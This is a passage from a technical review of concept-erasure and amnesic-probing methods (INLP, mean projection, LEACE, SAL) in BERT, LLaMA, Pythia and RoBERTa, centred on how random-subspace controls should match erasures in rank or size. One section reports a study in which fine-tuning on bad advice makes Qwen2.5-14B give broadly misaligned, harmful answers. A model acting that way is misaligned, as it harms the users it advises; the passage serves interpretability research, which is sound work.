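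Mean projection and LEACE caused much smaller losses than INLP. When coarse part of speech was erased with the words visible, the loss was 21.2 points with INLP, 7.3 with mean projection and 3.9 with LEACE. A new probe did no better after mean projection or LEACE than after INLP, so most of INLP's 21-point loss probably came from removing more than linear erasure requires.

The three properties still cannot be ranked with confidence by how much BERT relies on them. With both mean projection and LEACE, the loss is largest for fine part of speech, which has 45 labels, and smallest for coarse part of speech, which has 12. With more labels, the methods remove more dimensions and the labels draw finer distinctions between words. Either difference could increase the loss even if BERT relied on all three properties equally.

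Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run of each condition. They say that repeated runs, mainly of INLP, gave similar results. The controls for mean projection and LEACE also give a rough check on variation between runs, because they removed the same number of random directions. With the words visible, the accuracies of these paired controls differ by at most 0.27 points, while the smallest gap between an erasure and its control is 3.77. The KL divergences agree less well. For 41 random directions, one control gives 0.28 and the other 0.02, with nearly the same accuracy. A single run of each control can't show whether the draw that gave 0.28 was unusual or something else went wrong.

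INLP lowered accuracy on determiners, nouns and verbs more than mean projection and LEACE did, according to a breakdown by word class whose starting accuracies resemble those for masked words. On determiners, accuracy fell by 79.4 points with INLP and by 67.7 with each of the other two methods. On nouns, it fell by 16.2 points with INLP and 5.1 with mean projection, and rose slightly with LEACE. On verbs, it fell by 9.6 points with INLP and didn't fall with the other two. The large effect on determiners, which Elazar and colleagues had also found, therefore doesn't depend on removing hundreds of dimensions, but much of the damage to nouns and verbs apparently does. Accuracies such as 80 and 100 percent suggest that some classes contain only a handful of words, so the smaller differences may be noise.

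### LEACE at one layer of BERT at a time

Belrose and colleagues had compared LEACE with INLP on BERT two years earlier. They used 18 coarse part-of-speech tags and visible words, erased the tags from one layer at a time and let the later layers run normally. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of tags. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, but a probe could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one.

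INLP did the most harm at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. INLP also erases many other dimensions, which makes its effect hard to attribute to part of speech, so Belrose and colleagues concluded that part of speech affects BERT's predictions mainly at layer 11.

Their control removed 18 random dimensions, which suits LEACE but is far too few for INLP. The peak at layer 6 may therefore be partly generic damage, if removing 360 dimensions is especially harmful at that layer. When Elazar and colleagues used a control of matching size, with the words visible, INLP's effect beyond the control also peaked at layer 11.

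The control also helped expose an error in the submitted version of the paper, which reported that BERT predicted words better after random removal than before. Belrose and colleagues later traced this to a typo in the accuracy before removal, which should have been 0.928 instead of 0.892.

Later layers can rebuild what LEACE erases, as they did with INLP. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of spatial extent at one point in the model and found that, after a single attention sub-layer, a probe could read it almost as well as before.

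### LEACE at every layer of LLaMA and Pythia

To prevent such rebuilding, Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at every layer of a model, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE at the first layer, applied it, ran the altered hidden states through that layer, and fit LEACE again on the output, continuing this way to the last layer. Fitting all the erasers on the unmodified model would not work reliably, because each erasure changes the hidden states that later layers receive. INLP is impractical here because, according to Belrose and colleagues, using it at several layers does enough damage to reduce the output to gibberish.

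The experiments tested three LLaMA models from Meta and four Pythia models from EleutherAI, all of which predict the next token from the preceding text. An automatic tagger supplied the part-of-speech labels. They used about 4.2 million tokens to fit the erasers and another 4.2 million or so to evaluate the models.

For comparison, they also ran spectral attribute removal (SAL), an eraser from *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022). SAL finds the directions in which hidden states vary together with the labels and projects them out. Belrose and colleagues show that for two classes, SAL is mathematically the same as mean projection. The two are also equivalent for more classes if SAL removes every such direction, as it did here, because both then project out the span of the class-mean differences.

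The random control removed a subspace with as many dimensions as the class-mean differences span. Belrose and colleagues drew a new subspace for each minibatch, the small group of texts that the model processes together, and averaged the results, so the outcome doesn't depend on a single draw. Within a minibatch, however, they removed the same subspace at every layer, while LEACE fits a new one at each layer. LEACE can therefore affect more directions across the whole network than its control does.

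The results are in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower values mean better predictions.

| Model | No removal | Random | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
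| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Removing a random subspace made no visible difference to the LLaMA models and little to Pythia. Its largest effect, 0.09 bits, was on the smallest model, where the removed dimensions probably make up the largest share of the hidden state. LEACE increased the loss by at least 1.04 bits in every model. Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech, although some of the losses are higher than a model would get by predicting from word frequencies alone.

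Some results in the LEACE column come from a mixture of the LEACE and SAL projections. An oblique projection like LEACE can lengthen vectors, and in early runs the hidden states at some layers of some models grew until the computation broke down. Where LEACE would have increased the total variance of the hidden states, Belrose and colleagues mixed in enough of the SAL projection to prevent the increase. The mixture still makes the class means coincide.

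### Why two erasers can pass the control with different effects

Erasing part of speech from LLaMA 7B raised the loss by 1.04 bits with LEACE and 2.55 bits with SAL, while random removal left it unchanged. Both methods pass the control easily, but SAL makes part of speech look more than twice as important as LEACE does. Similarly, on BERT, mean projection reduced accuracy more than LEACE did for every property.

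*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) explains the difference in terms of a projection's kernel and range. The kernel is the set of vectors that the projection sends to zero, and the range is the subspace where the projected vectors land. SAL and LEACE have the same kernel, the span of the class-mean differences, but different ranges.

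In the example with nouns and verbs, suppose that the output layer needs the information in the first number but reads it from the second, which equals the first plus or minus 1. Mean projection sets the second number to 0, so the output layer loses the information. The first number still contains it, but the output layer's weights are fixed and don't read it from there. LEACE makes the second number a copy of the first, so the output layer can still use the information.

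Holstege and colleagues prove that retraining a linear classifier after the erasure, without a penalty on large weights, gives exactly the same predictions for any two projections with the same kernel. LEACE and SAL therefore disagree because amnesic probing leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Holstege and colleagues also measured this side effect in Llama models, using prompts about professions. Each prompt had one score for how strongly stereotypes link the profession to men and another for how strongly the word's literal meaning links it to men, as with "waiter" and "waitress". They erased the stereotype score from the last layer and estimated how much each score still affected the odds of the model continuing with "he" rather than "she".

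In Llama 2 7B, one additional unit of stereotype originally multiplied these odds by 3.59. The factor fell to 0.80 after SAL and 0.85 after LEACE, both fairly close to 1, which would mean no influence. For literal meaning, which the researchers wanted to keep, the factor fell from 15.71 to 5.90 with SAL but only to 12.14 with LEACE. LEACE suppressed the stereotype about as well as SAL and did much less damage to the related information.

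The random-direction control cannot detect this difference. Removing a few random dimensions from a large hidden state barely affects performance, so both erasers have a larger effect than the control, but the control provides no standard for how much larger either effect should be.

We can treat LEACE's figure as the more cautious one, at least at the final layer, because LEACE minimises the average squared change however we weight the directions. If we weight them by their effect on the output layer's scores, no other eraser of LEACE's kind that makes the class means coincide changes those scores less on average. SAL changes them more than erasing the property requires, and Belrose and colleagues say they would have overestimated the effect of part of speech if they had used SAL alone.

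However, a small average change can still alter a particular behaviour. Holstege and colleagues built a third eraser, SPLICE, which has the same kernel but a range that preserves the covariance between the hidden states and a chosen second property, in this case literal meaning. In Llama 2 7B, SPLICE reduced the stereotype factor to 0.79, much as the other two did, but raised the factor for literal meaning to 24.27, well above its value in the unmodified model.

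## What the random subspace should match: number of directions, rank or size of the change

The random controls for mean projection and LEACE removed as many directions as the erasures did, and they barely affected BERT's predictions. But they also barely changed its hidden states, so the comparison may not have been fair. A random subspace can match a concept subspace in the number of directions listed, the rank removed (the number of independent dimensions lost) or the removed share (the fraction of a hidden state's squared length that the projection takes away). These three measures differ in the BERT experiments, and in some cases the choice between them reverses the result of the test.

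### Directions and dimensions

Elazar and colleagues write that each round of INLP lowers the rank of the data by the number of labels, which would be 41 dimensions per round for dependency labels. In their re-run, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found a much smaller reduction. With the words masked, the rank fell by 425 over 18 rounds for dependency labels, or about 24 per round. For fine part of speech, the listed total for 20 rounds was 900 directions, more than the data's 768 dimensions, but the rank fell by 440.

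Random vectors don't overlap in this way. Until they span the whole space, each new one adds a dimension with probability 1. So 738 random directions remove 738 dimensions and leave 30, while 900 remove all 768. The results of the controls that removed all or nearly all of the space fit the earlier explanation that BERT then predicts the same word every time.

| Experiment | Random directions | Dimensions left | Word accuracy (%) | KL divergence |
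|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, dependency, masked | 820 | 0 | 4.67 | 7.77 |
| Re-run, fine part of speech, masked | 900 | 0 | 4.67 | 7.77 |
| Re-run, dependency, visible | 779 | 0 | 4.67 | 8.98 |
| Re-run, fine part of speech, visible | 765 | 3 | 4.86 | 8.90 |
| Re-run, dependency, masked | 738 | 30 | 9.24 | 7.06 |
| Original, dependency, visible | 738 | 30 | 12.31 | 8.11 |

Accuracy is exactly 4.67 percent wherever at least 768 random directions were removed, in both studies, whether the words are masked or visible. A constant prediction would be right equally often in all of these cases. The KL divergence still differs between masked and visible words because it compares the constant output with BERT's original predictions, which depend on whether the word is masked.

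In the original masked experiment, INLP's 820 directions gave the same results as the random ones, so they must have covered essentially the whole space. In the re-run, 900 INLP directions left a rank of 320. The overlap evidently varies between experiments, so no fixed correction to the direction count would work. But the number of dimensions removed is easy to compute. For an orthogonal projection *P*, it is the sum of the diagonal entries of *I* − *P*, and a control could remove that many random directions.

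The published ranks need some care. A projection cannot raise the rank of a matrix, but with the words visible, the reported rank of the data rose by 17 when mean projection erased coarse part of speech. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues suggest that the projection removed noise. A likelier cause is the way NumPy, the software they used, computes rank. By default, it does not count dimensions in which the data are very small compared with the largest one. If mean projection shrank the largest dimension, the cut-off fell and some dimensions previously below it were counted.

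The ranks after mean projection support this. They are 727 for dependency labels, 723 for fine part of speech and 756 for coarse part of speech, whether the words are masked or visible. Each is 768 minus the number of labels, so the projections apparently removed 41, 45 and 12 dimensions. In exact arithmetic one direction in each set is redundant, but rounding errors may have made it count as a separate dimension. INLP for dependency labels with the words masked left a rank of 335, so it removed at most 433 dimensions.

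### How much of a hidden state a random subspace removes

Two projections of equal rank can change a hidden state by very different amounts. If the hidden state is (3, 1), setting the first number to zero removes nine tenths of its squared length, and setting the second to zero removes one tenth. Removing a random subspace with *k* of the *d* dimensions removes *k*/*d* of the squared length on average, whatever the hidden state is.

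1. Scale the hidden state to length 1, so that the squares of its *d* numbers add up to 1.
2. Only the angle between the hidden state and the subspace matters. We can therefore keep the subspace fixed and choose the hidden state's direction at random instead. Let the subspace consist of the first *k* coordinates.
3. The removed share is then the sum of the first *k* squares.
4. All *d* squares have the same average, because no coordinate is special, and they add up to 1. Each therefore averages 1/*d*, and *k* of them average *k*/*d*.

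This holds for every hidden state, however unevenly BERT's hidden states are spread over the space. With 240 of 768 dimensions, the average share is 31 percent, and for a given hidden state it varies across random subspaces with a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points. The average is the same if we set randomly chosen coordinates to zero. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tried this as a second control and got the same results as with random directions.

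Their tables allow a check on the formula, because they give the average cosine between the hidden states before and after each removal. An orthogonal projection splits a hidden state into a part it keeps and a perpendicular part it removes. The cosine is the length of the kept part divided by the original length, so

cosine = √(1 − removed share)

and for random directions it should be about √(1 − *k*/*d*).

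| Random directions removed | Predicted cosine | Published cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 41 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 240 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 738 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 765 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 779 | undefined | −0.04 |
| 900 | undefined | −0.03 |

The two negative values must be rounding errors, since an orthogonal projection cannot produce a negative cosine and these hidden states should be exactly zero.

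The published table for visible words probably has the fine and coarse part-of-speech columns swapped for LEACE. In the row for LEACE's random controls, the cosine is 0.99 for 45 directions and 0.97 for 12, but according to the formula, 45 directions should give the lower cosine. LEACE's own cosines for fine and coarse part of speech are also in the opposite order to every other comparison in the two tables.

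### The concept directions hold much more

We can rearrange the formula to estimate how much of the hidden states each erasure removed, as 1 minus the squared cosine. We calculated the percentages below from the published cosines, except for the random controls, where we used *k*/*d*.

| Property | Mean projection | Its random control | INLP | Its random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency, masked | 34 | 5 | 75 | 96 |
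| Fine part of speech, masked | 39 | 6 | 78 | 100 |
| Coarse part of speech, masked | 23 | 2 | 44 | 31 |
| Dependency, visible | 31 | 5 | 90 | 100 |
| Fine part of speech, visible | 36 | 6 | 86 | 100 |
| Coarse part of speech, visible | 17 | 2 | 36 | 31 |

These estimates are approximate because they square the average cosine instead of averaging the squared cosines. Apart from rounding, this can only overstate the removed share.

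The calculation does not work for LEACE, which is not an orthogonal projection. In the earlier example with four points, LEACE moved a noun from (1, 2) to (1, 1). The cosine between the two is 0.95, so the calculation gives a removed share of 10 percent, but the squared length of the change is 1, which is 20 percent of the noun's original squared length of 5.

Mean projection removed a share of the hidden states roughly 6 to 14 times as large as its controls did, so those controls were too weak. The INLP control was too harsh for dependency labels and fine part of speech, where it removed more than INLP did. INLP and its control removed broadly similar shares only for coarse part of speech.

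The gap for mean projection is not surprising, because hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) notes that a single direction can explain a large proportion of the variance even in a random assortment of word vectors. Differences between class means can easily align with these directions, while a random direction captures only 1/*d* of a hidden state's squared norm on average.

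The comparison between concept and random directions depends on the width of the model. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) removed both kinds of direction in 472 combinations of concept and model. Removing the concept direction reduced the measured separation by 66.3 percent on average, and the median reduction was about 2,550 times that from a random direction. But removing a random direction reduced the separation at the chance rate of 1/*d*, where *d* is the model's width, so doubling the width would double this ratio even if the concept direction's effect stayed the same.

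### What fairer controls would probably have found on BERT

When a control with the same number of directions as the erasure didn't match it in rank or in the share removed, neither BERT study ran another control that did. But random directions remove a predictable share, so we can look for a published control that removes about the right amount. Both studies started from the same accuracies, which suggests that their results are comparable.

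In the re-run, INLP failed the control in four cases. For each case, the table shows how many random dimensions a fairer control would have removed and the closest results from Elazar and colleagues.

| Case | Accuracy after INLP | Dimensions for equal rank (at most) | Dimensions for equal share | Published random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency, masked | 16.96 | 433 | 576 | 24.69 with 675 removed |
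| Fine part of speech, masked | 13.94 | 448 | 598 | 24.69 with 675 removed |
| Dependency, visible | 8.74 | 658 | 694 | 12.31 with 738 removed |
| Fine part of speech, visible | 14.60 | 646 | 663 | 56.47 with 585 removed, 12.31 with 738 |

In the first three cases, the published control removed more dimensions than a match in rank or share would require, and still left higher accuracy than INLP did. In the fourth, the matching number of dimensions lies between those of two published controls, and INLP would probably have passed as well. The failures in the re-run therefore come mostly from counting overlapping directions as separate dimensions, and don't show that INLP's directions matter less than random ones.

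The controls for mean projection may instead have been too mild. When the words are visible, a published control happens to be nearly the right size for each property.

| Property | Random dimensions for equal share | Published random control | Accuracy after control | Accuracy after mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency | 239 | 240 removed | 90.21 | 79.49 |
| Fine part of speech | 276 | 264 removed | 89.65 | 65.39 |
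| Coarse part of speech | 132 | 133 removed | 92.56 | 86.87 |

The last control comes from the experiment on named entities, which used different texts and started at 94.00 percent. Mean projection still lowered accuracy more than the random directions did in all three cases. With the words masked, accuracy was 54.29 percent after removing 240 random directions, compared with 44.61 percent after mean projection erased dependency labels and 48.56 percent after it erased coarse part of speech. For fine part of speech, an equal share would take about 300 random directions, and neither study has a control with close to that many.

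This makes it unlikely that mean projection's effects come only from the size of the change. But these controls spread the change over hundreds of dimensions, while mean projection concentrates it in a few dozen. A subspace with the same rank and share as mean projection's would be a closer match, and it would have to consist of directions along which the hidden states are unusually large.

### A study that matched only the rank

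The same gap in the control affects recent work on much larger models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied why fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one field can make it give harmful answers in unrelated ones. Nadaf used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, whose hidden states have 5,120 dimensions. Before fine-tuning, the model read the same responses under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences between the hidden states under the two prompts gave a subspace of at most four dimensions at each of three layers.

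Fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7 percent of the model's answers broadly misaligned, as judged by another model. When Nadaf projected out the subspace throughout fine-tuning and then tested the model without the projection, the rate was zero. With a random subspace of the same rank, it was 27.5 percent. This is a variation on amnesic probing in which the model learns while the subspace is missing, but it raises the same question of what the random subspace should match.

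Nadaf points out that the control matched the rank, the layers and the operation, but not the share of the hidden state's squared length that the subspace held. A random four-dimensional subspace holds about 0.08 percent of that length, so projecting the subspace out barely changes the hidden state. Nadaf writes that the persona subspace holds much more, so the comparison confounds "this direction in particular" with "a direction the model measurably uses". A control subspace that the model uses as much as the persona subspace would have separated the two, but Nadaf did not run one.

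Nadaf's evidence for the larger share is fairly weak. It comes from a check that passes if even one persona direction at one layer has a typical component of at least 5 percent of the hidden state's length. A component of 5 percent corresponds to 0.25 percent of the squared length, about 13 times as much as a random direction holds.

In a second experiment, which did match the size of the change, Nadaf added a persona direction to the hidden states of the original model, and separately added a random vector of the same length. At the highest dose in the planned range, the persona direction made 45.4 percent of answers misaligned and the random vector made none. Matching the length works here because the length of an added vector is the size of the change. Length has no effect in a projection, since projecting out (0.6, 0.8) gives the same result as projecting out (6, 8). A projection control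 described as "norm-matched" may therefore not match the share removed.

### Matching the size directly

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, did match the amount removed. They asked whether several models trained on both text and images, including Chameleon-7B, use something learned from images when they reason about space in text. For Chameleon, they took the difference between the average embeddings of the text tokens and the image tokens, and projected this direction out while the model answered text-only questions.

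They measured how much more accuracy the model lost on spatial tasks, such as following directions on a grid, than on symbolic ones, such as evaluating logical expressions. For one block of layers, the difference was 15.2 points. When they scaled random directions to remove equally large components, the difference averaged −1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.6. The size of the removed components alone therefore doesn't explain why accuracy fell more on the spatial tasks.

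Scaling the random removal to match the size of the concept removal changes the operation. In a space of 768 dimensions, a hidden state's component along a random direction is typically about 3.6 percent of its length. If a concept direction holds 10 percent of the squared length, its component is about 32 percent of the length. Subtracting that much along the random direction means removing almost nine times the component that is there, which leaves a large component of the opposite sign. The scaled control measures how a shift of that size affects the model, but it does not erase the information along the random direction.

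*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used a size-matched control for LEACE on BERT. It erased negation, sentiment and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) at each of the 12 layers, and compared the results with random erasure of equal energy (squared length). The main outcome was how much closer the two inputs in a minimally different pair moved to each other after erasure. This measures the geometry of the hidden states, so it can't show whether BERT's word predictions depend on these properties.

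Another way to match the size of the change is to remove more directions until their combined contribution is large enough. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. The control picks other features in random order until their combined contribution is as long as that of the target features, within a set tolerance, and then removes them. Unlike scaling, this removes only what the hidden state contains, but it may remove more or fewer features than the target set has.

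### Fitting the control to real hidden states

Another approach is to run the same eraser on the same hidden states with shuffled labels. The class means then differ only by chance, and these differences are largest in the directions where the hidden states vary most. The resulting directions therefore depend on how the hidden states vary, unlike uniformly random directions.

Suppose two-dimensional hidden states have a variance of 9 along one axis and 1 along the other. Projecting out a uniformly random direction removes half of the total variance on average. Projecting out the difference between the means of two random groups from a large sample removes 70 percent on average, because that difference tends to point along the longer axis. Shuffling the group labels therefore brings the control closer in size to a real erasure, but the two sizes may still differ.

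Labels shuffled across tokens carry no information about which word a token is, unlike the arbitrary word labels that Elazar and colleagues used for one of their curves. A classifier trained on shuffled labels should do no better than chance, so INLP would stop at once. The control would therefore have to be forced to run for as many rounds as the real erasure.

*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) compared a direction that predicts a score from text representations with random directions and with a direction learned from shuffled scores. The learned direction held 1.63 to 4.82 percent of the variance in the five representations studied, while random directions averaged 0.049 to 0.259 percent. A new probe could not read the score after the learned direction was projected out, but projecting out the direction learned from shuffled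 scores hardly affected the probe. The experiment did not test whether projecting out the learned direction changes a model's behaviour.

*Prior Directions* (2026) combines shuffling with size matching. It builds its subspaces from differences between paired hidden states, and the control subspace from the same hidden states with the pairs shuffled. It then scales each control edit to the length of the real one, so that the only intended difference is the edit's direction. But a control subspace fitted to the same data can resemble the real one. As the paper notes, two sets of edits can overlap heavily even when their subspaces overlap only moderately, if most of each edit lies along a few directions that are nearly the same in both subspaces.

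Neither Elazar and colleagues nor Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran the shuffled-label control on BERT. For mean projection, this control would take little compute because it needs only new class means.

### Borrowing a subspace from another model

In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) took their control subspace from a second copy of the model, trained separately on the same tasks. They trained small transformers with 128-dimensional hidden states to do modular arithmetic in two artificial languages with no tokens in common. For each language, they found the eight directions along which the model's average hidden states for different answers varied most.

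When the models learned only addition, removing one language's answer subspace lowered accuracy in the other language by 98.9 percentage points at the final hidden state. Removing the answer subspace of a separately trained model lowered it by 0.1 points, as did removing a random subspace. In models that also learned to pick the larger of two numbers, removing the separate model's subspace lowered accuracy by 22.9 points, and removing the random one lowered it by 23.4.

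This control keeps the rank, the task and the fitting procedure the same, but it was nearly equivalent to a random subspace. Training from a different starting point puts the same information along unrelated directions, and the borrowed subspaces overlapped with the model's own about as much as random subspaces would. There is no reason to expect them to hold more than about *k*/*d* of the hidden state, so borrowing a subspace does not solve the problem of matching the size of the change.

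### Matching how active features are

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) chose their controls by how often and how strongly features are active. They pushed Llama-3.3-70B off topic by adding an irrelevant feature to its hidden states. The model sometimes interrupted itself and returned to the question, and it did so successfully in 3.8 percent of responses. Setting 26 features linked to self-correction to zero reduced this rate to 2.8 percent.

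The control used three sets of 26 other features with similar activation frequency and average strength when active. Removing these gave a self-correction rate of 4.2 percent, within the margin of error of the original rate. This rules out the explanation that removing any 26 comparably active features suppresses self-correction.

The match may have been poorer while the model was off topic, though. McKenzie and colleagues measured activity on ordinary responses, without the irrelevant feature. When the model went off topic and then corrected itself, the 26 target features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in responses without self-correction. Unless the control features also became more active there, removing the target features changed the hidden states more. Matching the strength of each feature also doesn't guarantee that the combined changes are the same size, because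 the features' contributions can reinforce or cancel each other.

### When a matched control removes something useful

The main objection to controls of matched size is that they may remove information the model needs. To remove a third of BERT's hidden states with about 40 directions, a control has to use directions in which the hidden states are large, and BERT probably stores useful information there. If this control does as much damage as erasing part of speech, BERT may still rely on part of speech, because both removals could have destroyed something important. If erasing part of speech does clearly more damage, the evidence that BERT relies on it is stronger than a comparison with uniformly random directions can provide.

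Matching the size may also remove part of the effect the experiment is meant to measure. BERT's output layer multiplies the hidden state by fixed weights, so a component changes the scores more when it is larger. If training made the part-of-speech component large because that helps BERT predict words, then its size is part of how BERT uses part of speech, and a control of equal size partly cancels out the contribution of size.

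The control directions might also carry some part-of-speech information. Researchers could prevent linear overlap by choosing directions perpendicular to the concept subspace, but then they cannot always match the size of the change. Mean projection removed about 34 percent of the squared length when it erased masked dependency labels, so a perpendicular control of equal rank would have to remove just over half of the remaining 66 percent with about 40 directions. INLP removed about 75 percent on the same labels, which leaves only 25 percent, so no perpendicular control can match it.

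## Null results, chance and the number of random draws

Sometimes erasing a property and removing random directions both leave a model's performance almost unchanged. This happened when Elazar and colleagues erased phrase boundaries from BERT with the words visible. A control of matching size can't help interpret this result, because there is no drop to explain. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* tested whether such a result means that the model doesn't use the property, using a task in which two known features determine the right answer.

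### Two features that determine the answer

The task is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. The sentence pairs came from a dataset that Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI*. They took sentences with a gap and filled the gap with a different noun or noun phrase in each half of a pair. Two features then decide whether the second sentence follows:

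- **Word relation.** The second noun can be broader than the first (apples, fruit), narrower (fruit, apples) or unrelated.
- **Monotonicity of the context.** In an upward context, a broader noun keeps the sentence true: "She bought apples" implies "She bought fruit". In a downward context, such as a negated sentence, a narrower noun does: "She didn't buy fruit" implies "She didn't buy apples".

The test portion of the dataset contains 5,356 pairs.

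| Context | Second noun broader | Second noun narrower | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | follows (1,103) | doesn't follow (1,103) | doesn't follow (502) |
| Downward | doesn't follow (1,066) | follows (1,066) | doesn't follow (516) |

Always answering "doesn't follow" would be right for 59.5 percent of these pairs. Neither the context's direction nor the word relation improves much on that by itself. The second sentence follows in 41 percent of upward contexts and 40 percent of downward ones, and using the word relation alone gives at most 60.2 percent accuracy.

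### Erasing the features and the answer

The 2023 experiments covered two versions of BERT and three of RoBERTa, a closely related model. All five were trained for the task on either SNLI or MNLI, two large collections of sentence pairs, and three were trained further on HELP, a dataset that provides more examples of downward contexts. The researchers ran INLP on the hidden state that feeds into the model's final classifier, then passed the projected state to the unchanged classifier. They did this for each feature separately, for the six combinations of the two features, and for the correct answer.

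The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy before | Word relation | Monotonicity | Both features | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MNLI and HELP | 79.8 | +0.06 | −0.09 | +0.32 | −1.57 |
| RoBERTa, double fine-tuning | 80.0–80.2 | +0.11 | 0 | −1.67 | −16.53 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 57.2–57.4 | +8.99 | −0.43 | −2.27 | +0.10 |
| BERT, SNLI and HELP | 45.5–46.0 | +0.28 | −2.35 | +13.68 | 0 |
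| BERT, SNLI | 49.0–50.7 | +1.05 | −6.25 | +7.45 | 0 |

In 15 of the 20 cases, accuracy changed by less than 2.5 points. The first two rows matter most because only those models do the task well. Erasing either feature, or both, hardly affected them, and removing a few random directions made no difference. Erasing the correct answer lowered the first model's accuracy by 1.57 points and the second's by 16.53, to 63.7 percent.

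The other three models started below the 58 to 60 percent they would have scored in every portion of the dataset by always answering "doesn't follow", so their results are hard to interpret. The largest improvement in the table came from erasing both features in one BERT model, which raised its score to 59.4 percent. That improvement may be a result of damage, since the model would score about the same if the erasure made it answer "doesn't follow" every time. The two zeros in the last column probably occurred because INLP had nothing to find. Before any erasure, probes predicted the correct answer from the BERT models' hidden states only 47 and 42 percent of the time.

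### Why erasing the answer changed so little

After INLP, a new probe predicted the correct answer from the first RoBERTa model's hidden states with 40.6 percent accuracy, while the model's own classifier still reached 78.2 percent. INLP had therefore left information about the answer that the classifier could use, even though the new probe failed.

A probe can miss information the classifier uses for several reasons. Erasure may not carry over fully to new text, even with LEACE, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. The property may also survive in a form that linear probes can't detect. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* sets this possibility aside because a linear final classifier couldn't use such information. But RoBERTa's standard classifier contains a nonlinear layer, which could use it if the projection came before that layer.

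Even a linear classifier can sometimes recover an erased property. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) studies classifiers that compute one linear score per class and convert the scores to probabilities. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a two-class classifier's predictions reveal nothing about the erased property, but that with more classes the predictions can reveal it completely.

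For example, suppose that a single number *x* remains after erasure. It is 0 when the second sentence follows from the first and otherwise −1 or 1, equally often. Because *x* averages 0 in both cases, a trained two-class linear probe does no better than one that ignores *x*. Models trained on SNLI or MNLI, however, normally choose between entailment, neutral and contradiction. If the scores for these are 0.5, *x* and −*x* respectively, entailment scores highest when *x* is 0 but not when *x* is −1 or 1, so the classifier correctly detects whether the second sentence follows in every pair.

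*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* favours another explanation, that INLP removed too few dimensions from a large hidden state that stores the same information in several places. Leaving some of these copies behind is a form of incomplete erasure, since INLP is supposed to continue until no linear copy is left. Random removal had no effect because it removed so few dimensions. RoBERTa's hidden states have 1,024, so removing ten random ones takes away about 1 percent of the squared length of each direction the classifier uses.

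The small size of the subspace INLP removed doesn't explain why removing it had no effect. A linear classifier with three outputs uses only three directions, and removing those three would leave it giving the same answer to every input.

A more ordinary explanation for the single-feature results is that RoBERTa may combine the features into an answer in its earlier layers and need only that answer by the last layer. Neither feature predicts the answer well by itself, so INLP could erase one completely and leave the answer in place. The model would still use the feature, but before the point of removal. This explanation can't account for the model's accuracy after INLP erased both features together. The answer depends only on their combination, so an erasure that really hid all six combinations from the classifier would have hidden the answer too.

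That leaves the possibility that the models never used the two features and relied on some other regularity in the sentences. The researchers think this is unlikely, because the models that do the task well also encode both features clearly. Even if true, it would explain only the results for the features, not those for the answer.

### Keeping only the probe's directions

The researchers also ran the reverse test, which they call mnestic probing. It multiplies each hidden state by *I* − *P* instead of *P*, which keeps only the directions that INLP found. In the earlier example with *w* = (0.6, 0.8), the noun (2, 1) becomes (1.2, 1.6) and the verb (1, −2) becomes (−0.6, −0.8). The probe's scores are still 2 and −1, but the rest of each vector is gone.

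They began with the directions from the first round of INLP, added those from later rounds one step at a time, and measured accuracy at each step. Accuracy rose immediately for the correct answer and the combined features, and much faster than when they added random directions. It rose almost as fast for the word relation. For monotonicity, accuracy did not rise dramatically faster than with random directions, and the researchers did not conclude that the classifier depends on monotonicity.

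Amnesic probing tests whether the classifier needs the directions, and mnestic probing tests whether they are enough. The first RoBERTa model could do almost as well without INLP's directions for the correct answer, while keeping only those directions restored accuracy quickly. These results suggest that the answer was also available elsewhere in the hidden state.

The weak result for monotonicity is expected from the dataset, since monotonicity alone gives almost no information about the answer. The strong result for the word relation is more surprising, because knowing only the relation allows at most about 60 percent accuracy. If the relation directions brought a model close to its usual 80 percent, they must have carried other information, perhaps the answer itself. The paper warns that probes can pick up correlated features in this way.

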